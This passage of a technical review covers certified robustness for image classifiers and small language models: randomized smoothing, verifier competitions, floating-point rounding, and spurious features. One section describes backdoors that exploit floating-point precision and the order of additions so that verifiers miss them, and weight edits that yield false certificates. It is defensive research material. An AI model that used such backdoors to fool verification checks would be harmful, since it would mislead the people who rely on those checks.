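Cohen and colleagues used n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, so for each image the chance of returning a false radius is at most 0.1%. Over 10,000 images, the expected number of false certificates is at most ten. Abstentions are never false certificates, but they lower certified accuracy.

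The number of samples has a large effect on the radius. If σ = 0.5 and 99 of 100 copies agree, the lower bound on p is 0.911 and the radius is 0.67. If 99,000 of 100,000 agree, the radius is just under 1.15. The radius is limited even when all n copies agree, because the lower bound on p is then α^(1/n). For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, this bound is 0.99993 and the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. The maximum is 3.2σ with 10,000 samples and only 4.3σ with a million.

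Prediction without a certificate is much faster. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify an image but 0.15 seconds to predict its class from 100 noisy copies. The prediction procedure also abstains if the most common predicted class among the copies does not lead the second most common by a statistically significant margin. It abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

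A certificate does not prevent such abstentions. Near the edge of the certified ball, the winning class may have barely more than half the votes, so an attacker can make the system abstain often, even though the proof is correct and the ideal vote g never changes.

### Choosing the noise level

For a given vote share, doubling σ doubles the radius, but the base classifier then has to classify noisier images. In a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical Euclidean length of 194, more than a hundred times the radii computed above. Ordinary training does not include images this noisy, so Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifier on noisy images.

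"Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing" reports an ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25 that had a clean accuracy of 67% and a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5. It could not certify any image at radius 1, because the largest radius it could certify was 3.8σ, or 0.95. With σ = 1, certified accuracy was 12% at radius 3, but clean accuracy fell to 44%.

Choosing σ separately for each image can soften this trade-off. But an attacker who alters the image may then also alter σ, which the derivation above assumes is fixed. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, proved that σ only has to be constant within the certified ball. They use a second smoothed classifier to choose σ and certify that choice. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the overall failure probability is at most the sum of the two certificates' failure probabilities.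 On CIFAR-10, this took about 60% longer than ordinary smoothing.

### The limit of dimension

An ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d, where d is the number of pixel values, because changing every value by ε moves the image a Euclidean distance of ε√d. For a 224 by 224 colour image, √d is about 388, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers a change of about 0.33/255 per pixel value, about a third of the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

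For an image of this size, covering an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, one of those used in the CIFAR-10 experiments described earlier, would require an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. Certifying that radius with 100,000 samples requires σ of at least 3.2, although pixel values range only from 0 to 1. Replacing a background moves the image even further, by an ℓ2 distance of about 55 if half of the pixel values change by 0.2 each.

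Changing the noise distribution does not solve this problem. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum et al., 2020) proves that if a noise distribution guarantees ℓp robustness at radius ε for every base classifier, with p > 2, then the noise variance in 99% of the pixels must be at least of order d^(1−2/p)ε², with a factor that depends on the gap between the two leading classes. For ℓ∞, the standard deviation must therefore grow at least in proportion to ε√d, so in high dimensions the noise eventually overwhelms the image.

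*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) shows that a method using only the probability of classifying the noisy input correctly cannot certify useful accuracy at ℓ∞ radii beyond the order of 1/√d, where d is the input dimension. Gaussian noise already attains this rate, so a better noise distribution can improve the radius only by a constant factor. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) also finds that Gaussian noise scales with d essentially as well as any noise distribution can.

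These theorems limit the robustness that can be proved from the vote share alone. They do not show that any particular network is fragile, and certificates that use more information about the classifier may still prove more. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) analyses this possibility in theory. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) instead smooths in lower-dimensional spaces and derives an ℓ2 radius for the full image from the results.

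Cohen and colleagues observe that images with more pixels can also tolerate more noise. If a 56 by 56 image is enlarged to 224 by 224 by repeating each pixel sixteen times, averaging each block of sixteen recovers the small image and divides the standard deviation of the noise by four. The large image can therefore tolerate four times the σ and get four times the ℓ2 radius, which keeps the guarantee per pixel value constant. This works only to the extent that the extra pixels are redundant.

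### Denoising before classification

Smoothing long required specially trained classifiers, so it could not use the best existing ones. Denoised smoothing removes this requirement by placing a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier and treating the pair as the base classifier f. The proof assumes nothing about f, so a bad denoiser reduces the votes for the correct class but does not invalidate the certificate.

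Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove Gaussian noise. In training, such a model receives images of the form

x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · noise,

where the noise has variance 1 and the timestep t determines α_t. Smoothing produces x + ε instead. Multiplying this by √α_t gives an image of the right form if

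σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t.

For σ = 1, the matching timestep has α_t = 0.5. These diffusion models use pixel values from −1 to 1, so Carlini and colleagues halve the resulting radius to express it on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

Diffusion models normally generate a picture in hundreds of small steps. Carlini and colleagues instead use the model's estimate of the clean image after a single step, which is faster and led to more accurate classification. They argue that the noisy image already contains all the available information about the original. Each further step adds new noise, and more of the picture's content comes from the denoiser rather than the original.

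Their ImageNet system combined a diffusion model of 552 million parameters with a classifier of 305 million, without retraining either. The classifier alone has an accuracy of 88.6% on images without noise. The smoothed system they used for radius 0.5 had a clean accuracy of 82.8%.

Imperfect denoising accounts for part of the remaining loss. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, show that the denoised image equals the original plus σ times the denoiser's error in estimating the noise. As σ grows, the denoised images look less like the classifier's training data. Some show features of another class, which Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, call hallucination.

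Jang and colleagues fine-tune the classifier on denoised images, leaving out those it no longer assigns to the original class, since training on them would teach it wrong associations. Hedayatnia and colleagues also fine-tune on denoised images, but they search for the noise that most confuses the classifier after denoising and train on the resulting images.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

The table gives certified accuracy in per cent at several ℓ2 radii, for pixel values between 0 and 1.

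| Work | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | Noise samples per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues (2019) | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 | 100,000 |
| Carlini and colleagues (2022) | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 | 10,000 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues (2025) | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 29 | 10,000 |
| Sun and colleagues (2025) | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 | – | 10,000 |

Hedayatnia and colleagues report the highest figures, but from only 100 test images, so their 74% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 images, and Carlini and colleagues certified 1,000. Jang and colleagues provide some independent support for the gain at radius 2, where they reached 39.4% with their own fine-tuning.

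Sun and colleagues' figures are lower partly because they report a single system for all radii, while the other rows take the best noise level for each radius. In their own comparison, the single system's advantage is at radius 2, where a fixed σ of 0.5 certified nothing because its ceiling is 1.6. The fixed σ did better at radii 0.5, 1 and 1.5, with 64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8%.

Large radii require almost unanimous votes. With σ = 1, 10,000 samples and α = 0.001, a certificate for radius 3 needs at least 9,997 votes for the same class. A method can therefore raise certified accuracy by making the votes on easy images more unanimous, without classifying more images correctly. For example, *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports that on ImageNet, taking five votes instead of one for each draw of the smoothing noise raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy.

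### Reducing the number of samples

According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with 100,000 samples each takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) makes certification nearly ten times faster by replacing much of the sampling with a formula for how noise passes through a local linear approximation of the network. With Laplace noise on CIFAR-10, it reports a certified accuracy of 84.3% at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 and 76.1% at a radius of 3, compared with 69.8% and 29.2% for the best earlier results in its comparison. However, a linear approximation can overstate the true vote share, so such figures are certificates only if the method also bounds the approximation error.

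*RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote shares, then uses calibration images to turn the predictions into radii that hold with high probability. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also proposes substitutes that need less computation. Their guarantees are marginal, meaning that they hold on average over images and not for each image. Such calibration normally assumes that new images come from the same population as the calibration images. This assumption fails if waterbirds start to appear on land more often.

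## What certificates cost, how far they scale and where they break

Deterministic verifiers need no noisy samples, and their proofs hold for each image without a confidence level. But they are slow, work best on networks with reduced clean accuracy, and scale poorly to large models. The main public record of these limits is the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), whose organisers run research groups' verifiers on the same problems, using equally priced machines.

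### The verification competition

In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked seven tools, with 16 main and 9 additional benchmarks. A year later, Ladner and colleagues ranked 13 tools, with 24 main and 6 additional benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won both times.

Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and nothing if it runs out of time. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, then add up the benchmark scores. The maximum for the main track is therefore 2,400, but a tool can reach it without solving every problem. The table shows selected results for the 3,373 problems in the 2026 main track.

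| Tool | Place | Score | Counterexamples | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 2,344.0 | 1,182 | 1,982 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 2,278.6 | 1,161 | 1,947 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,813.6 | 1,093 | 1,586 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1,725.5 | 998 | 1,639 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 665.3 | 1,007 | 544 |

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that tries an attack and then linear bounds, without splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs, so the more elaborate methods help mostly with proofs. These percentages don't apply to typical images, because the proposers of several image benchmarks removed the problems that plain CROWN could prove.

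The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, is largely the work of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University used the agent to create it over two months. Vibecheck combines mostly known techniques, including linear bounds, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a GPU. It finished ahead of every returning tool except the winner, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it.

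Verifiers have also become much faster on small networks. Some properties of the aircraft networks of Katz and colleagues originally took days to check. These networks are still a benchmark, and the time limit for each property is now 116 seconds.

### The cost in time and accuracy

One of the 2026 benchmarks uses six image classifiers trained with MTL-IBP, the mixture of attacks and interval bounds described earlier. Before the competition, the benchmark's proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. All the networks have seven layers, and the wide versions have more neurons per layer. TinyImageNet contains 64 by 64 pixel photographs in 200 classes. The last column counts both certified and undecided images, which gives the highest accuracy the network could have under worst-case perturbations.

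| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided | Certified or undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
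| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the wide network has lower certified accuracy than the standard network but may still be more robust. Its true worst-case accuracy lies between 60.28% and 74.61%, and the standard network's range falls entirely within those bounds. The verifier is too slow to determine which network is more robust. Across all six networks, it spent about 830 hours on 2,994 images without reaching a decision on any of them.

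Melis and colleagues separated the accuracy lost by making a network robust from the accuracy lost by making that robustness provable. They adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 for a radius of 8/255. Its clean accuracy was 73.55%, and it classified 41.99% of test images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks. The verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. They then used this network as the teacher for a certifiable one with the same architecture, which reached a clean accuracy of 53.69% and a certified accuracy of 35.84%. Making the network certifiable therefore lowered clean accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points. At a radius of 2/255, the same procedure lowered it by 9.5 points, and certified accuracy was 65.08%.

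At a radius of 8/255, AutoAttack failed on 36.69% of the images for the certifiable network, less than one percentage point above the network's certified accuracy. A better verifier could therefore raise that certified accuracy only slightly. Further progress at this radius has to come from training or a different architecture.

Progress has been uneven. At 2/255, Gowal and colleagues' best certified accuracy in 2018 was about 50%, compared with 66% in the table above. At 8/255, a well-tuned version of plain interval training reaches 35.28%, only about half a point below the best ReLU network in Melis and colleagues' comparison. No single design is best in all these settings. SortNet, a Lipschitz-constrained network without ReLUs, reaches 40.39% at 8/255 but only 56.94% at 2/255 and 18.18% on TinyImageNet.

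### Network size and perturbation size

The largest image classifier in the main benchmarks is VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters and takes 150,528 input values. Its benchmark has 18 problems, which range from changing one randomly chosen input value to changing all of them at once. The time limit averages 20 minutes per problem.

The benchmark for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, uses far smaller networks, reduced to two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, about 1/2,000 as many as VGG-16. A normalisation step that is hard to bound was also replaced. The models' clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about 60%. Each problem is to prove, within 100 seconds, that no change of up to 1/255 per pixel value alters the prediction.

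Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to certify. When a single pixel value varies, many neurons in VGG-16 don't change at all and others keep their sign, so the network is close to linear over the perturbation set. When every value varies, many more neurons are undecided, meaning they could take either sign. A perturbation set large enough to include a new background would leave even more undecided.

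Transformers pose a further difficulty because their attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input. If two factors can differ from their middle values by up to r₁ and r₂, every linear lower bound on their product is too low by at least r₁r₂ at the centre. Halving both ranges reduces this error to a quarter, but no number of splits removes it, whereas a ReLU becomes exactly linear once the verifier knows the sign of its input. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tightens the bounds by making the linear formulas adjustable. Its method verifies many cases that earlier ones could not, and its advantage grows with the depth of the network.

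Memory is another limit. A linear bound on a neuron has one coefficient for each input value. VGG-16's last convolutional layer has 100,352 neurons, so if all inputs vary, the lower bounds for this layer alone take about 60 gigabytes. The GPUs that the leading competitors used have 24 gigabytes. A verifier can save memory by processing the neurons in batches, but this takes longer. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) instead splits the work across several GPUs, using techniques developed for training large models. This lets larger networks fit in memory but doesn't tighten the bounds.

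Lipschitz certificates avoid most of this work. Murray (2026) notes in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that such a check takes milliseconds and that recent research has applied it to models with billions of parameters. However, useful certified radii require a network designed to have a small, tight Lipschitz constant.

### What has been proved about language models

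GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, is among the largest models for which researchers have reported certificates. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies GPT-2's choice of the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The proof must show that the chosen token's score stays above the scores of the other 50,256 tokens in the vocabulary.

The method represents each set as a zonotope, which is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by an unknown factor between −1 and 1. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also uses zonotopes to verify language models. Unlike intervals, zonotopes allow different scores to share the same factors. Suppose one token's score is 5 + 2β and another's is 3 + 2β, where β is between −1 and 1. Their intervals, [3, 7] and [1, 5], overlap, but the first score is always higher by 2.

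Tracking all 50,257 scores this way would take too much computation, so the method tracks only the K highest-scoring tokens and uses a cruder bound for the rest. In one set of 50 samples, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* reports 25 cases of agreement and no unsound verdicts. The other 25 passed the comparison with the top K tokens and failed only because of the cruder bound.

These guarantees are narrow. The same work tested its method on BERT-tiny, a sentence classifier with 4.4 million parameters, using a perturbation set of small changes to the vectors that represent the words. Such a proof covers replacing a word only if the new word's vector lies within the set. The GPT-2 result covers only a single next token, not a longer answer. In 2026, the NeuralSAT team published ZonoGPT, a proposal for larger models.

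The competition's safeNLP benchmark takes a different approach to language. It leaves the language model unverified and uses it only to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, which the benchmark reduces to 30. A classifier with about 4,000 parameters then decides, for example, whether a user is asking if the chatbot is human. The proposers generated variations of each sentence that keep its meaning and drew the smallest box containing all their lists. A proof for this box covers every generated variation, including some that change many words. It may not cover other variations, because their lists can fall outside the box.

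### Proofs about real numbers and networks in floating point

Most proofs are about a network that computes with exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds after every operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. In 64-bit arithmetic, it equals 1. The order of the additions also matters, because 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 equals 1 at either precision.

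*No Soundness in the Real World* uses such sums to build backdoors, hidden mechanisms that change a network's behaviour under certain conditions. One backdoored digit classifier was 98.11% accurate at one precision and 0.11% accurate at the other. Another backdoor responded to the order of additions, which depends on the hardware and software. Even with the same GPU and software library, the network with this backdoor was 98.11% accurate when it processed images in batches of ten and 0.11% accurate when it processed them one at a time.

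The study then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on these networks. All ten configurations detected the backdoor triggered by batch size, but none reliably detected the one triggered by precision. They also all missed a third backdoor, which is triggered only by a few rare orders of addition and never fired in the environments tested. Interval bounds remain valid for the deployed network if its precision, rounding rule and order of operations are fixed and the verifier follows them exactly. These conditions are difficult to meet on parallel hardware, which often changes the order of operations from run to run.

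These backdoors are deliberate sabotage, so they don't show how often ordinary networks get false certificates. Murray tested three ordinarily trained image classifiers for false certificates, using a formally verified Lipschitz certifier that computes in exact arithmetic. False certificates existed, but only at ℓ2 radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A search through ordinary 8-bit images found none at the classifiers' standard radii, which are between 0.141 and 0.3. With 16-bit arithmetic, false certificates appeared at radii of up to about 0.009, so the problem grows when developers reduce precision to save memory.

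Murray then altered the weights of the digit classifier. He added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, but in floating point the large numbers cause large rounding errors. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found another image within that radius that the network classified differently. A similar change to a CIFAR-10 classifier, using four million instead of one million, produced 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of those issued.

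Rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so a larger Lipschitz constant wouldn't solve the problem. Murray instead bounds the rounding error over the whole ball and requires a margin large enough to cover both that error and the Lipschitz term. This reduced certified accuracy only slightly except on CIFAR-10, where high-precision measurements made before deployment recovered most of the loss.

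Rounding also complicates the competition's scoring. In earlier editions, the organisers accepted counterexamples that satisfied the constraints only within a small tolerance, so one tool's proof and another's counterexample could both count as correct. In 2026, they checked inputs exactly and ran every counterexample in a fixed software environment. If the resulting output missed the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still got its points, but the counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof.

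### Errors in the verifiers

A programming error can also cause a verifier to issue a false proof. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a verdict of "proved" usually comes without evidence. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, makes this point and notes that verifiers contain more than 20,000 lines of code and that researchers have repeatedly found soundness bugs in them.

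Competition results are a weak test for such errors. When tools disagree, the organisers reject a claimed proof only if another tool supplies a valid counterexample. Under the scoring rules, guessing "proved" therefore gains points on average if the chance of being caught is below one in sixteen. SobolBox, which finished twelfth, searches for violations by sampling and optimisation, and reports "proved" if the range of outputs it found contains no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox returned 204 such verdicts, and the organisers recorded only two incorrect results or missing counterexamples for it.

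Problems with known answers provide a better test. Some of the SoundnessBench problems in the 2026 competition have planted counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find, and a tool is unsound if it certifies any of these problems. Another benchmark encodes 100 logical formulas as ReLU networks, much like the hardness proof described earlier. Half of the formulas have a solution, and the correct verdict is known for each of the 100.

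Troxell and colleagues build networks that are robust by construction, which also reveals tools that wrongly report a counterexample. One of their constructions starts with the function

t + ReLU(a − x) + ReLU(x − b),

which equals t for every x between a and b. If each input's permitted range lies between its own a and b, the later layers receive the same values for every input in the set. They can then be arbitrarily deep and complicated without affecting the answer. Troxell and colleagues' tests exposed several problems with numerical tolerances and an implementation bug in popular verifiers.

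A lasting remedy would be for verifiers to output checkable proofs, such as the search trees described earlier. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition. Checking these proofs would catch errors in the search for them, but a proof that is correct for real numbers could still fail for a network that runs in floating point.

### Whether certificates make a model secure

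Even a correct proof about the deployed network may give users less protection than they expect. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply model security. A certificate issued without the correct label does not show that the prediction is right. It also cannot show whether someone has already altered the image, because an adversarial example can receive a certificate too.

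If a classifier gives the same class 75% of the votes for every possible input, randomized smoothing certifies a radius of 0.67σ for every image, even though the classifier ignores the image.

Cullen and colleagues also point out that attackers can choose changes outside the certified set, such as rotating or shifting the image. Certificates can help an attacker who has access to them, by showing which distances are not worth searching. They are most concerned that people will take the word "guarantee" to mean general protection and neglect other defences. They call for research into how users understand certificates, so the size of this effect is unknown.

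The opposing view is that a narrow proof is still valuable because it rules out a whole class of attacks, including ones not yet invented. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues that models in security-critical uses must at least resist small perturbations, and that certification ends the contest between attacks and defences for those perturbations. It also suggests that accuracy, robustness and certifiability may not conflict in principle. The loss of 20 percentage points that Melis and colleagues measured doesn't refute this, since it may reflect the limits of current training methods.

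Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection improves security, and this is true even for an image that has already been altered. Suppose an attacker can move an image by at most r, and the system receives an image x′ with a certified radius larger than r. The original image must then lie inside the certified ball around x′, so the network gives both the same prediction. The certificate proves that any attack within the limit didn't change the prediction, though it doesn't show whether an attack took place.

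How much this helps depends on the attacker. With a certified accuracy of 66%, about a third of the test images are either misclassified or lack a proof, and an attacker who can choose the image will pick one of those. The argument also requires a known limit on how much an image can change. A company might be able to justify such a limit for some attacks, but no comparable limit applies to the difference between X-rays from two hospitals, or between photos of the same bird in front of a lake and in front of a forest.

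## The view that small-perturbation certificates miss shortcuts and may favour them

A certificate for small pixel changes does not show which features a network uses. Critics also argue that such certificates can favour networks that use the wrong ones. A small perturbation may disturb the shape of a bird more easily than a large area of water, so a network that relies on the water may look more robust.

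### Two classifiers with true certificates

Two linear classifiers, A and B, each take a core feature and a spurious feature as inputs. The sign of the core feature determines the correct label, and the spurious feature usually has the same sign. At the input (1, 4), the correct label is positive. Model A gives each feature a weight of 0.5, while model B gives the core feature a weight of 1 and ignores the spurious one. The certified ℓ∞ radius is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute weights.

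| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Margin at (1, 4) | 2.5 | 1 |
| Certified ℓ∞ radius at (1, 4) | 2.5 | 1 |
| Margin at (1, −4) | −1.5 | 1 |

Both certificates are true, but they rank A above B, even though A fails when the spurious feature flips from 4 to −4 and B does not. A's certificate doesn't cover the flipped input, which is a distance of 8 away.

A's certificate guarantees only that the prediction stays constant. Inside A's certified ball, the core feature can fall by more than 1, which makes it negative and changes the correct label. At (−1, 2), for example, the correct label is negative, but A still predicts positive with a margin of 0.5. A classifier that is right everywhere can't have a radius larger than 1 at (1, 4), so any extra radius must come from the spurious feature.

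Averaging over a test set does not remove the problem. Suppose that 95% of the test inputs are (1, 4) and 5% are (1, −4). For perturbations smaller than 1, which preserve the label, A has a certified accuracy of 95% and B of 100%. These are also their ordinary accuracies, so certification adds nothing to the comparison. For perturbations between 1 and 2.5, A still has 95% but B drops to zero, so certified accuracy favours the wrong model.

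Training for a large radius can also produce a model like A. The next table shows which weights maximise the certified radius at one input, where the core feature is 1. It includes the ℓ1 norm, which limits the total change across all features.

| Norm | Best weights if the spurious feature is 4 | Best weights if the spurious feature is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | equal | equal |
| ℓ2 | core 1, spurious 4 | core 1, spurious 0.5 |
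| ℓ∞ | spurious only | core only |

With the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms, the best model always uses the spurious feature, but with the ℓ∞ norm it does so only if the spurious feature is larger than the core feature.

### Why an attacker makes spurious features useful

The same pattern appears when the features are only partly correlated, as Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, showed for linear regression. Their model predicts a number Y from a list of features X:

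Y = X·θ* + W.

X follows a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ, and W is independent Gaussian noise with variance σ_w². The true weights θ* are zero for all spurious features, which are correlated with the core features but add no information about Y once the core features are known. With unlimited data, ordinary regression therefore recovers θ* and gives the spurious features zero weight.

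Adversarial training instead minimises the average worst-case squared error,

L(θ) = E[max (Y − (X + δ)·θ)²], over all δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε.

The attacker can shift the prediction by at most ε‖θ‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and can always choose the direction that makes the error worse. The largest squared error is therefore

(|Y − X·θ| + ε‖θ‖_q)².

Without an attack, the error Y − X·θ is Gaussian with variance

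σ_θ² = (θ − θ*)ᵀΣ(θ − θ*) + σ_w²,

and its average absolute value is √(2/π)σ_θ. Expanding the square gives the closed form

L(θ) = σ_θ² + 2√(2/π) ε σ_θ‖θ‖_q + ε²‖θ‖_q².

The attack affects the loss only through ε‖θ‖_q. Training therefore trades some accuracy for a smaller weight norm. This norm is the largest absolute weight for an ℓ1 attacker, the Euclidean length for ℓ2, and the sum of the absolute weights for ℓ∞.

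Suppose a spurious feature is almost a copy of a core feature. Changing the weights on the core and spurious features from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) hardly changes the predictions. The largest weight falls from 1 to 0.5 and the Euclidean length from 1 to 0.71, but the sum stays at 1. Training against an ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker therefore favours spreading the weight across both features, while training against an ℓ∞ attacker does not. If the spurious feature is three times as large as the core one, the weights (0, 1/3) give almost the same predictions, and their sum is only 1/3. Training against an ℓ∞ attacker then also favours using the spurious feature.

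Moayeri and colleagues explain this in terms of the attacker's perturbation budget. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker who has to disturb more features can change each of them less. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by ε, however many there are, so adding features offers no protection unless ε is small compared with their size.

In simulations with two core and three spurious features, the share of squared weight on the spurious features rose with ε under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. Under ℓ∞ attacks, it rose only after the researchers scaled up the spurious features. They then added random noise to the correlations, and models that used all the features were consistently more vulnerable to this shift than models restricted to the core features.

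The theorem concerns adversarial training, but for a linear model it applies equally to certified training, because the provable worst-case loss equals the true one. The theorem doesn't cover deep networks, where the two losses differ. It also assumes that core and spurious features are separate inputs. An image's background fits this assumption fairly well, but an object's colour does not.

### Tests on twenty networks

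Moayeri and colleagues also tested twenty adversarially trained ImageNet networks, one ResNet-18 and one ResNet-50 for each of five ℓ2 budgets from 0.25 to 5 and five ℓ∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. The table compares them with ordinarily trained networks of the same architectures.

| Benchmark | Change to the images | ℓ2 networks | ℓ∞ networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | backgrounds from random classes instead of the object's own | 9 of 10 lost more accuracy | 5 of 10 lost more accuracy |
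| Waterbirds | birds on the opposite background | 10 of 10 lost more accuracy | 6 of 10 lost more accuracy |
| RIVAL10 | noise on the object or on the background | relative sensitivity to the object fell | relative sensitivity to the object fell |
| Salient ImageNet-1M | noise on core or other regions | relative sensitivity to core regions fell | no consistent fall |

The fifth benchmark, ObjectNet, contains photographs of household objects in unusual places and positions, taken from unusual angles. On ObjectNet, the adversarially trained networks kept a smaller fraction of their ImageNet accuracy than the ordinary ones. On images with blur or noise, which damage object and background alike, this fraction was about the same for all networks. The extra loss of accuracy therefore seems specific to shifts that break correlations.

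The differences were largest at high budgets. With random backgrounds on ImageNet-9, the ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy and the one trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 lost 18.9%. But the second network was also much less accurate on ordinary ImageNet images (56.13% compared with 75.80%), which might explain why it relied more on backgrounds. Lower accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because the ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 had an accuracy of 74.14% and still lost more on Waterbirds than the ordinary network.

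The evidence that ℓ∞ training increases reliance on backgrounds is much weaker. On ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds, close to half of the ℓ∞-trained networks lost more accuracy than ordinary ones when backgrounds changed, about what would be expected if the training had no effect. On a wider version of ResNet-50, ℓ∞ training sometimes reduced this loss. Moayeri and colleagues note that lower overall accuracy may contribute to this, but that their theory would not explain a real reduction. This uncertainty matters because most deterministic certified training uses ℓ∞ balls.

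Moayeri and colleagues also tested whether a spurious feature can make a network harder to attack. They tinted CIFAR-10 images red for five classes and green for the other five, with a small share of exceptions. They trained networks with standard training and attacked them on test images with the same tints. Networks trained with more reliable tints were more accurate under attack, and the differences in accuracy were up to four times as large as on unattacked images.

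The tint is large enough to make this plausible. It raised one colour channel by 0.25, about eight times the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 that researchers often use on this dataset. An attacker with that budget can't remove the tint, but may be able to disturb finer details of the object.

Later theory supports the distinction between norms. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, studied linear classifiers with one core and one spurious feature. They trained a classifier, perturbed the data to attack it, and trained a second classifier on the result. With ℓ2 perturbations, the second classifier was generally worse on data without the correlation. With ℓ∞ perturbations, it was often better if the correlation was moderate. It could also be better under a strong correlation if the two classes were easier to separate by the core feature than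 by the spurious one.

In these experiments, features that are easier to separate are also larger, so the last result agrees with the scale condition of Moayeri and colleagues. The benefit under moderate correlation is new and might help explain why some wide networks relied less on backgrounds. But Wang and colleagues used only synthetic data, and their theoretical comparison used perturbations of 0.01 for features with average sizes between 0.5 and 3.

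### Robustness to changes that alter the label

Model A's certificate covered inputs whose correct label had changed. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that this can happen with a real certified network. They searched for invariance-based adversarial examples, the opposite of ordinary ones, in which a small change to the input leads people to assign a different label but does not change the network's label.

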